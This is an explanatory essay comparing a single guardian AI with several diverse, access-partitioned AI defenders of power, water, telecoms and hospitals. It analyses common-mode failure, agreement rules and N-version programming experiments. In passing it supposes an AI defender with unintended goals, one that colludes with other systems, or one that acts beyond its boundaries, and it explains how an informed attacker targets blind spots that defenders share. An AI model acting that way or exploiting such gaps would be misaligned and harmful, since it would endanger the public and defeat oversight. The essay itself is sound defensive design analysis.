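# Several diverse AI defenders with partitioned access instead of one guardian AI

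## One guardian AI or several limited defenders

A guardian AI is a single AI system with access to all the infrastructure it protects: the power stations, water works, telecoms networks and hospitals of a region or country, and the computers that run them. It watches for attacks and dangerous faults and acts to stop them. The alternative is to divide this job among several AI defenders built by different makers. Each defender protects part of the infrastructure and has permission to read or change only that part.

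The argument for dividing the job among several AIs is that one bad system should then do limited damage. The objections are that attackers ignore the divisions, and that defenders that have to consult one another lose time and miss things. Which argument is stronger is largely an empirical matter. The answer depends on questions that engineers asked about aircraft and reactors long before anyone asked them about AI, especially whether separately built systems fail independently.

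### Why a guardian would need wide access

Infrastructure services depend on one another. Water pumps run on electricity, grid operators send commands over telecoms links, and a hospital needs all three. US Energy Department officials say AI already helps to model dependencies among critical systems, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). A defender that can read only the water utility's data will detect that the pumps have stopped. It cannot tell whether the cause is a burst pipe, a grid fault or an intruder who came in through the phone company, and each calls for a different response.

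The other reason is speed. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models by having them attack operational technology (OT) in an isolated laboratory. OT means the computers that open valves and trip circuit breakers. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the network's edge to an industrial control network. That figure is only a rough guide to attacks on a staffed utility. But if real attacks move at a similar pace, a guardian that already has permission to cut a connection has a large advantage over a defender that must ask first.

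The same permissions make the guardian a single point of failure. A bad update, a stolen administrator key, an input crafted to fool the model, or a goal its makers never intended could compromise the protection of every service at once. Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together from one cause. A system connected to everything also has a large attack surface (the set of points where an attacker can enter), and an intruder who gets in at one point may gain access to the rest. There would also be no second system of similar ability to catch the guardian's mistakes.

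### Drexler's case for many systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the main early statement of the alternative. Drexler described superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation, engineering design or building new services. Much writing on AI risk at the time assumed that superintelligence would be a single agent with its own goals. In Drexler's account, the services don't have to act as a single mind, so a society wouldn't have to rely on one for its safety.

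Drexler's argument for diversity starts from ordinary engineering practice. People who develop a complex system compare several proposals, send the design to outside reviewers, and have a "red team" attack it while a "blue team" defends it. These practices all require independent parties. Drexler claims that AI can supply them at any level of ability, because developers can produce many systems with different tasks and different information. An existing counterargument was that very capable agents with the same knowledge, objectives and theory of rational choice would converge until several of them amounted to one. Drexler treated this as a problem for all-purpose, goal-seeking agents that task-focused systems need not share. He also held that collusion among diverse systems would be fragile, but this is disputed.

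The report also sketches a possible defence. Very capable AIs would first compete as attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers' methods but give the defenders far more resources. Societies would then deploy security services well ahead of the threats, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and keep ample means of blocking them. The aim is a world that could live alongside AI agents with alien or hostile values.

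Drexler contrasted this with the scenario in which one AI with the right values takes control of the world. He objected that nobody can define human values in a way that people would generally accept, that nobody could build a system that people would trust to optimise the world, and that powerful actors would probably move against such an AI before it succeeded. These objections apply much less to a guardian for one region's utilities, which needs no complete theory of human values. Trust would still be a problem, because the region's government would have to trust one system with control of all the utilities.

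Drexler, though, proposed only part of the idea of limited defenders. The chapter on security services lists functions but doesn't specify which system may access which power station. Drexler did favour giving each system only the information relevant to its task, and noted that dividing complementary capabilities across organisations could make them more transparent to one another and more interdependent. But Drexler also warned about narrow divisions. Good translation needs broad, integrated knowledge of the world, and Drexler expected that expertise would be best split among specialised modules with soft boundaries, drawn for performance rather than to restrict any one module. Defending a region may well require the same kind of broad, integrated knowledge.

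All of this is argument rather than experiment, and it predates today's large language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from what the report anticipated. One divergence that matters for defence is that a single general model now does many jobs for many customers, so separate services no longer imply separate underlying systems.

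### Who builds the defenders, and what each may touch

A region can adopt design diversity without partitioned access, or the reverse, though discussions of "many AIs" tend to merge the two decisions. Design diversity means deliberately building differences into systems that do the same job, in the hope that they will not share faults. Partitioned access means that each defender has permission to see or change only its own part of the infrastructure.

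Partitioning access limits the damage a single failure can do, and using diverse systems lowers the chance that defenders fail together. Suppose a region runs four copies of one model and restricts each copy to one service. A thief who steals one copy's credentials gets access to only one service, but a trick that fools one copy will very likely fool the other three, and the thief can repeat it. If the region instead uses systems from four different makers and gives each one full access, a flaw specific to one system leaves the other three working, but any one of the four could black out the region on its own.

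Having a backup for each of the region's defenders conflicts with limiting their access. If the defender of the power grid stops working, another can take over only if it also has permission to operate the grid's breakers. When two or more defenders hold permissions over the same part of the region, their access overlaps. But the rule of least privilege, which computer security applies to both people and programs, gives a system only the permissions its current task needs. On a normal day a backup defender has almost nothing to do on the grid, so a strict reading of the rule would leave it with no access.

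One could grant the permission only in an emergency, but then some person or program must grant it quickly and correctly while an attack is under way. Whoever controls that step can reach every service, so the step has the same weakness as a single guardian. Granting permission slowly and carefully avoids some of that danger, but the permission then arrives late.

### Three layouts for one region

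AI could defend a region's power, water, telecoms and hospitals in several layouts. In layout A, one guardian covers all four services. In layout B, four defenders from four makers cover one service each. In layout C, those four defenders cover two services each, so that every service has two defenders from different makers.

| Service | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Guardian | Defender 1 | Defenders 1 and 4 |
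| Water | Guardian | Defender 2 | Defenders 1 and 2 |
| Telecoms | Guardian | Defender 3 | Defenders 2 and 3 |
| Hospitals | Guardian | Defender 4 | Defenders 3 and 4 |

Layout C forms a ring, with each defender sharing one service with the neighbour on either side. Other arrangements would also give every service two defenders. For example, the region could assign two makers' defenders to power and water and the other two to telecoms and hospitals, but then no defender could compare data across the two halves. The ring gives four of the six possible pairs of services a defender that sees both, while the split arrangement does this for only two.

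If a single defender stops responding, layout A loses all protection, layout B leaves one service unprotected, and layout C leaves none unprotected, provided the surviving partner does not share the fault. How likely that is depends on how independent the makers' systems are. If a single defender starts doing harm, it can reach four services in layout A, one in layout B and two in layout C. The backup in layout C therefore doubles the number of services one rogue defender can harm compared with layout B. It also doubles the number of permissions an attacker could steal, from four to eight.

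### Missed action and wrong action

A defender can fail through a missed action, which is a failure to act against a threat, or a wrong action, which is harm it does by acting when it should not, such as shutting down a healthy substation because its readings looked odd. When a defender controls breakers and valves, wrong actions can be just as bad as missed ones, though people tend to think of missed actions when they picture failed protection. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers, was a wrong action.

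Government cyber agencies and AI makers both recognise the danger. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that a model of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. If the plant changes and the model does not, real attacks may start to look normal and normal operation may start to look like an attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) credits AI with helping to detect intrusions and respond to attacks, but warns of new risks when AI systems act beyond their intended boundaries. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, described a programme in which security firms use models from the AI company Anthropic to fix flaws in utilities' systems, and noted that it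 is unclear how they will test and deploy the fixes without disrupting operations.

In layout C, the region also needs a rule for when a service's two defenders disagree, since a majority vote can't break the tie. If either may act alone, a threat gets through only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either can shut the service down. If both must agree, false alarms do less harm, but one silent defender can block every response. The region could set the rule separately for each action, for example by letting either defender block a suspicious login but requiring both to agree to a blackout.

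### How coverage gets lost

Coverage is the share of threats that at least one defender can see and stop in time. A guardian with full access has the best chance of high coverage, at least while it works properly. Dividing the job can lower coverage even if every defender does its part perfectly.

Dividing systems among several defenders can leave gaps between their territories. The power company and the telecoms company each regard the radio link between a substation and its control room as the other's responsibility. The same contractor services control equipment at the water works and the hospitals. In layout B, an attacker could use either route without entering any defender's territory. Overlapping territories help only if they include the link, and drawing them well requires knowing in advance where the gaps are.

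Other threats show up only in combined data. Suppose an engineer's account logs in to the power company from one continent and, five minutes later, to the telecoms company from another. Each login looks ordinary by itself. The guardian in layout A can compare them, but no defender in layout B or C can. Layout C has defenders that read some pairs of services together, such as power and water or hospitals and power, but none reads both power and telecoms or both water and hospitals. It does no better than layout B at detecting a pattern that appears only across three services. Defenders could share their records, but sharing takes time and effort, opens a new channel for an attacker to exploit, and makes their access less partitioned the more they share.

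Some threats call for action in several places at once. Suppose malicious software is spreading to the grid over telecoms links, and the safe response is to move the hospitals to their own generators, then isolate the infected substations, then cut the links. If these steps happen in the wrong order, the hospitals lose power or the defenders lose contact with the substations. A guardian can run the whole sequence, while in Layout B three defenders have to agree on it and keep to it as the attack continues. The coordination cost is the performance they lose by having to exchange information and agree, compared with one system that sees everything.

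Finally, a defender's access may be too shallow or too slow to protect its own part of the system. It may be allowed to read an alarm log but not to close the valve, or it may need a human to sign off on every change. If an attack takes 16 minutes and approval takes half an hour, the result is a missed action. A single guardian can have the same problem, and operators have good reasons to restrict any AI in this way. ASIS's *Security Agencies Issue Guidance on Safely Implementing Agentic AI Capabilities* describes how the cyber agencies of five countries urge organisations to adopt AI agents with care. An operator that worries more about wrong actions will grant shallower access and have to accept more missed actions.

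### Deployments in late 2026

In late 2026, AI makers mostly help infrastructure operators find and fix flaws in software, which is some way from any of the three layouts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to one model for about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, after some 50 initial partners had used it to scan their code. In October Anthropic (2026) added a programme for the operational technology behind power grids, water systems and transport. According to Sabin, its eleven founding partners include CrowdStrike, Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. Johnson's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company concedes AI cannot fix many of the things that make infrastructure hard to defend. A region that hired four of these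 firms might think it had layout B while all four relied on one maker's model. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI offers water systems, electricity providers and local governments subsidised access, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* puts the commitment at $1 billion. Because both makers seek the same kinds of customer, an operator could start to assemble something like layout C. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* also mentions investigating suspicious activity, which goes beyond work on code. But an Accenture intelligence chief, in CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article from August, said groups of autonomous defensive agents were possibly more than a year away. None of these announcements and reports describes an operator that splits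 permissions among different makers' AIs, although an operator that did so might have reasons to keep quiet about it.

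## What probability theory says about systems failing together

Layout C gives every service a second defender. How much it helps depends on how often both defenders miss the same threat. If each missed one threat in a thousand, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in a million. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to explain the appeal of stacking AI safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion, if their failures were independent.

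Two systems fail independently if a failure of one makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, noted that early writers on redundant software hoped that "independent" versions built by "independent" teams would fail "independently". Only independent failure has a formal definition, and keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee it. Littlewood and Strigini thought it was rarely, if ever, correct to claim that two systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, had a one-in-a-million chance of failing together.

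### Why separately built systems miss the same threats

In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs from one specification, and the programs run together and vote on the output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, explains why keeping the teams apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently. The same argument applies to AI defenders facing threats.

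Makers might build any of a range of defenders for a given job. A threat's difficulty, θ, is the share of these possible defenders that would miss it, so θ is 0 if every defender would stop the threat and 1 if none would. If a region picks one defender at random and faces a random threat, the probability p that the defender fails is E[θ], the average of θ over all threats.

Now the region picks a second defender, separately from the first. Against one particular threat, each defender misses with probability θ and the two misses are independent, so both miss with probability θ². But nobody knows which threat will come next, so the region has to average θ² over all of them:

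P(both miss) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance, which here measures how widely difficulty varies from threat to threat. The result would be p² if failures were independent, and the variance is the excess over that. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every threat is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

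Suppose 1% of threats are hard, with θ = 0.5, and the other 99% are easy, with θ = 0.005. Then:

- A single defender misses 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995 of threats, or about 1%.
- Independence predicts that two defenders both miss 0.00995² of threats, or about 1 in 10,000.
- The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² = 0.00252, or about 1 in 400.

The two defenders fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, because a miss by one is evidence that the threat is hard. The chance that the next threat is a hard one is 1%. Once the first defender has missed it, that chance rises to about 50%, and the chance that the second defender also misses it rises from 1% to 25%. This can happen without copied code, a common supplier or a leak between the makers. The second defender is still well worth having, since it cuts missed threats by a factor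 of four, but if failures were independent it would cut them by a factor of a hundred.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applied the same reasoning to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. Ghanem proposed measuring independence by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the example above has a ratio of about 25. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Ghanem also warned that buying from different vendors removes only some of the overlap, because their models may have learned from the same public data. Shared training data would be another reason for AI defenders to find the same threats hard, besides the difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

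### When the hard threats differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both systems come from the same pool, so that a threat that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If two makers use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty for every threat, θA and θB, and its own average failure rate, pA and pB. The joint failure rate becomes:

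E[θA θB] = pA pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when threats that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when threats that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Two systems can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 1% of threats are again hard for each method in the example, but that no threat is hard for both. About 1 in 13,400 threats then get past both defenders. This is slightly better than the 1 in 10,000 under independence and more than thirty times better than the 1 in 400 when the hard threats are the same for both. Most of that gain depends on keeping the overlap very small. If the two sets share half their hard threats, the joint failure rate is still 13 times the rate under independence, and if they share a tenth, it is still about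 three times that rate.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and thought better-than-independent failure might turn out to be a mathematical curiosity. They did defend the weaker conclusion that, with each single system's failure rate held fixed, a pair built by different methods should on average do better than a pair built by one method, because different methods will always differ somewhat in what is hard for them.

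The review also reports a theorem for cases with fewer methods than systems. If any one working system is enough to prevent failure, and the methods are otherwise equally good, the best design uses every available method and spreads them as evenly as possible. A region with four defenders but only two underlying AI models should therefore use each model twice. In layout C, defenders 1 and 3 should use one model and defenders 2 and 4 the other, so that both models protect every service. If defenders 1 and 2 shared a model, one trick that fools that model could leave the water works with no protection.

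### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini classified the ways of making systems differ by how much the designer knows about the causes of failure. With separation, the designer only keeps the systems apart, for example by using different premises, different power supplies and teams that don't talk to each other. At best, this makes their failures independent, and Eckhardt and Lee's result explains why it can't achieve even that while both systems face the same threats.

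Forced diversity means imposing differences, such as a different algorithm or programming language for each system, without knowing exactly which failures this will prevent. AI defenders might be required to use different base models, or one might watch network traffic while the other watches pressures and voltages. The covariance can then fall, possibly below zero. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, found that even systems measuring different physical quantities would probably fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because the same events can be hard to judge from either set of readings.

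In tailored diversity, the designer picks a second defender that is strong against the threats that get past the first, which requires knowing each system's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, using the example of intrusion detectors, that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair.

Suppose half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half use poisoned software updates. Detectors 1 and 2 each miss 1% of the password attacks and 19% of the update attacks, or 10% overall. Detector 3 misses 25% of the password attacks and 1% of the update attacks, or 13% overall. If the detectors fail independently within each type of attack, detectors 1 and 2 together miss 1.8% of attacks, while detectors 1 and 3 together miss 0.22%. A buyer who looked only at average scores would choose detectors 1 and 2, which together miss about eight times as many attacks. Littlewood and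 Strigini therefore wanted testers to publish detection rates by type of attack, which few did at the time.

### Probability against deliberate attackers

Littlewood and Strigini argued that probability applies to deliberate attacks because the defender doesn't know what will come next, even though the attacker may. Some security specialists have objected that it doesn't apply because attackers choose what to do. People had raised a similar objection about software bugs twenty years earlier. A program with a bug fails every time it meets the same conditions, so they called its failures "systematic" and denied that they were random. But the failures are still uncertain to the operator, who doesn't know which conditions will come up next. For one-off events, such as an attack by a hostile government, Littlewood and Strigini treated a probability as a strength of belief. They conceded that statistical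 extrapolation for such attacks is close to impossible.

They also argued that probability models are useful even when their inputs are rough estimates. Some comparisons between designs hold over a wide range of assumptions, and a written calculation lets others see which assumption they dispute. The alternative is to call a system "sufficiently secure" without saying what "sufficiently" means.

This is a good argument for using probability, but attackers don't choose threats at random. As Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged, attackers who discover a hole may exploit it intensively, which shifts the mix of threats towards those that get through. In the earlier example, two defenders with the same hard threats both miss 0.25% of a random mix. An attacker who has learned which threats are hard, and sends only those, gets past both 25% of the time. If the two defenders have different hard threats,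 the same attacker can only pick threats that are hard for one and easy for the other, and gets past both 0.25% of the time. Diversity therefore helps more against a well-informed attacker than against random threats, and an average failure rate may be a poor guide to what such an attacker can achieve.

### The three layouts in numbers

Comparing whole layouts calls for a cruder model, since nobody can list the difficulty of every threat. Engineers often replace the spread of difficulties with one shared cause that defeats every system at once, and treat all other failures as independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes this model for two safety barriers and notes that even a fairly small shared cause can dominate their joint failure. If the shared cause strikes with probability c, and each system otherwise fails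 with probability q, then n systems all fail with probability:

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Adding systems shrinks the second term very quickly and does nothing to c.

Reliability engineers use the term beta factor for the fraction of a system's failures that come from a shared cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. Suppose the guardian and each defender fail to protect against 1% of threats, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that affects every defender. Then c is 0.1% and q is about 0.9%.

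| Missed threats | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four services unprotected | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one service unprotected | 1% | 3.65% | 0.13% |
| Average number of services unprotected | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The figures for layout C assume that either of a service's two defenders may act alone. Total loss of protection is a tenth as likely in B and C as in A, and the shared cause is almost always responsible. If failures were fully independent, the chance of total loss would be one in a hundred million. Adding a fifth or sixth defender would not noticeably reduce the 0.1% chance of total loss.

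Layouts A and B have the same average loss of protection. In both, each service is protected by one system that fails 1% of the time, so on average 4 × 1% = 0.04 services are unprotected. Layout B replaces an occasional loss of protection for all four services with more frequent losses for one. This is better if the region can cope with one unprotected service, for instance by sending its engineers there, but would be overwhelmed by four.

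Layout B can do worse than layout A, the single guardian, if its services bring one another down, because an attacker who gets past one defender may then be able to stop everything. If that always happened, layout B would lose the whole region 3.65% of the time, against 1% for layout A. Layout B becomes worse once the loss of one service has more than about a one in four chance of taking down the other three. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar reversal with redundant internet servers, where extra servers only give an attacker more places to start if corrupting one can subvert the whole set.

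Layout C avoids this problem because a service loses protection only if both its defenders fail. The defenders can also be somewhat worse than the guardian, as they may well be when each sees only half the region. If a tenth of their misses were still shared, each could miss about 4% of threats before layout C left any service unprotected as often as layout A does.

But that margin applies only to misses that the other defender can catch. No defender in layout C can catch an attack that shows up only in combined power and telecoms data, so dividing access is itself a shared cause of failure. If such attacks make up one threat in a hundred, and the guardian would have caught them, layout C loses its whole advantage.

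### Wrong actions and the agreement rule

Defenders also do harm by acting when they shouldn't. Suppose a harmless but unusual event, such as a storm or a mass software update, leads each system to take a damaging action 1% of the time, and a shared cause again accounts for a tenth of those cases. Suppose too that a wrong action damages every service the system can reach.

A guardian then does harm after 1% of such events, and damages all four services. In layout B the chance that at least one defender does harm is 3.65%, because there are four of them, but each reaches only one service. The average is 0.04 damaged services per event in both layouts. In layout C, with either defender free to act, the chance is again 3.65%, but each defender reaches two services, so two on opposite sides of the ring are enough to damage all four. The average nearly doubles, to 0.076.

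The region can change this by requiring a service's two defenders to agree before either acts. If the equipment itself enforces this rule, a single faulty defender cannot do any damage. The chance that any service suffers a wrong action then drops from 3.65% to 0.13%. But if one defender is silent, the other cannot respond to a real threat, so the chance that some service is unprotected rises from 0.13% to 3.65%.

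Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often real threats occur. Let M be the harm from a missed threat, W the harm from a wrong action, and k the number of harmless oddities for every real threat. With equal error rates, letting either defender act does less harm on average when M is greater than kW. If oddities outnumber threats a hundred to one, a missed threat has to do more than a hundred times as much harm as a wrong action to justify this rule. Blocking a suspicious login easily passes that test because a mistaken block wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but cutting power to a city may not.

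The defenders must also judge separately. Ghanem observed that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it, and the same presumably holds for a defender that sees its partner's conclusion first. The agreement rule then has much less benefit, with the same drawbacks.

Adding a third defender to each service and taking a majority vote improves on both rules. Each service is then unprotected about 0.12% of the time and suffers a wrong action about 0.12% of the time. With two defenders, under either rule, one of those figures is 0.11% and the other is 1.9%. The third defender raises the number of sets of permissions from eight to twelve. Majority voting also has a weakness that Eckhardt and Lee identified. If a threat fools 60% of all systems, one defender misses it 60% of the time, but a majority of three misses it 65% of the time, and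 adding voters makes this worse. Even without such threats, voting can require more programs than independence predicts. In one hypothetical case that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, it took seventeen programs instead of five to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion.

All these calculations assume that adding a defender leaves the others as good as they were. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear plants may reduce security. His three reasons were common-mode errors, guards who leave the work to one another, and managers who take more risks because they feel safer. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for two of the three. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that such effects occur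 but argued that more guards could still bring a substantial net benefit. Software doesn't shirk, but the people who run it might relax one defender's alarm settings because they trust another to catch what it misses.

### What agreement costs in time

Agreement also takes time, and a correct response that comes too late is a missed action. Let F(d) be the probability that one defender reaches the right decision within d minutes, and assume the two defenders' decision times are independent. If either defender may act, the region waits only for the faster one, so it responds in time with probability 1 − (1 − F(d))². If both must agree, the region waits for the slower one and then e minutes for them to exchange messages, so the probability is F(d − e)².

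This example assumes a deadline of 16 minutes, the time Booz Allen Hamilton's AI attackers needed in the laboratory. Each defender takes five minutes on average, with many quick decisions and a few very slow ones (an exponential distribution), and two defenders who must agree need another two minutes to confer. One defender alone would be too late for 4% of attacks. If there are two and either can act, the figure falls to 0.2%. If both must agree, it rises to 12%, far more than the 1% failure rate in the earlier calculations. Requiring agreement also raises the pair's average response time from two and a half minutes to nine and a half.

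If complicated attacks slow both defenders down, the gap between the rules narrows, because the faster and slower decisions then come closer together.

### How big is the shared cause?

The beta factor of one tenth used for the layouts came from ordinary redundant equipment. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, applied the beta factor to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They cited a range of 0.5% to 5% for deliberately diverse electronics, but derived about 46% from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families. They called that figure indicative only, because the judges scored text rather than auditing anything and because it is the largest share consistent with the data. They assumed 90% for an auditor from the same model family as the system it audits.

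The next table repeats the calculation for missed threats with those shares, keeping each system's total failure rate at 1%. For the single guardian, every figure would be 1%.

| Share of failures from a common cause | All services unprotected, B or C | At least one unprotected, B | At least one unprotected, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 3.9% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.65% | 0.13% |
| 46% | 0.46% | 2.6% | 0.47% |
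| 90% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |

At 1%, dividing the job makes total failure a hundred times rarer. At 46% it roughly halves the risk, and at 90% there is little reason to use four defenders. The choice between a guardian and several defenders depends heavily on this percentage, which the models take as an input. Eckhardt and Lee's variance has the same problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* states that everything depends on this variance, yet it is hard to estimate, so the model is essentially conceptual.

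Results from earlier projects also don't settle how often diverse programs will fail together. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) shows that one well-known set of test results can be summarised in two ways. Pairs of programs failed together 30 times as often as independence predicts, but only 1/64 as often as single programs failed. For a new system whose programs are a hundred times more reliable, the first ratio gives a joint failure rate of one in a billion and the second gives one in ten million, and no theory establishes which ratio would still hold. The nuclear industry also has trouble with shared causes of failure. Its US regulator, the NRC, has worked on revised guidance for modelling them, including the basic step of deciding which components belong in the same group.

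An assessor can partly get around this problem by setting an upper limit on joint failure. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues showed that multiplying the highest plausible failure rate of one system by the highest chance that any particular fault is present in it gives such a limit. If a defender misses at most 1% of threats and no single fault has more than a one in ten chance of being present, a pair should miss at most 0.1%. The proof assumes that a fault in one system doesn't make the same fault more likely in the other, which is hard to believe of two defenders built on the same AI model.

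Otherwise they saw no practical way to judge the correlation except by testing the complete system extensively. By the standard calculation in their longer review, it takes about 4,600 realistic trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one threat in a thousand. After any change to the software, the cautious course is to treat it as a new system and restart the count. Makers of AI models change them often.

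## Experiments on whether independently built systems share faults

Only testing can show how often separately built systems fail together. The tests closest to the case of AI defenders examined programs that different people or AIs wrote to the same specification, and AI models that answered the same questions.

### Twenty-seven programs for one anti-missile problem

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the first experiment designed to test independence. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, all taking advanced computing classes, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections, check them against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification,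 all in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any book, since two competing companies might also use the same textbook.

Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random cases, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. For each case a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and one wrong result counted as a failure.

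Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have by chance, and on some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, they got strikingly similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty would predict.

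### Objections and a reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment mainly complained that the result reflected casual programming by students, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. UCLA's own experiment with six control programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the team removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted faults in the code but never tested whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own programs, many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and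 some were in different parts of the program. They added that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

The critics also thought that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, compared with UCLA's 64 pages. The reply was that UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which gives programmers fewer ways to differ. On isolation, all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. One Californian with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

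One dispute was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system fails only if a majority gives the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson objected that a system that gives no answer has failed too. AI defenders can likewise fail by taking a wrong action or by missing a necessary one. Three defenders that misread an attack in three different ways will not agree on a harmful response, but they will still miss the attack.

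NASA then led a larger study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, another of the critics, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the study reached the same conclusion about independence. Later work gave the critics some support. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment co-authored by Michael Lyu, the third former student. The experiment found that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can drastically reduce coincident failures, although this is still far from making failures independent.

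Both sides could accept that voting helps. In the 1986 experiment, votes among three programs failed on average in 4 cases per 100,000, about 17 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed nearly 500 times less often than the average single program.

### The same test with AI coding agents

N-version programming has been rare because writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that AI has made programs cheap to produce.

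In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, ran 23 models between them. Each model had to write the anti-missile program in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case entry test.

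On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 produced the 429 coincident failures mentioned earlier, which are cases that at least two programs got wrong. That is nearly four times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the overlap, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 cases and would often have failed alongside others by chance. The researchers counted 419 joint failures among the 13 Pascal programs, where independence would give about three.

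Using different agent systems, which usually meant different makers, reduced shared faults only somewhat. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems (55%), both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. In about a third of the mixed pairs, the failures overlapped no more than chance would predict, compared with about one in nine of the same-system pairs.

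Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much bigger. For example, a circle of radius 5 covers the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they don't. The students' programs in the original experiment had also failed together mostly on geometry.

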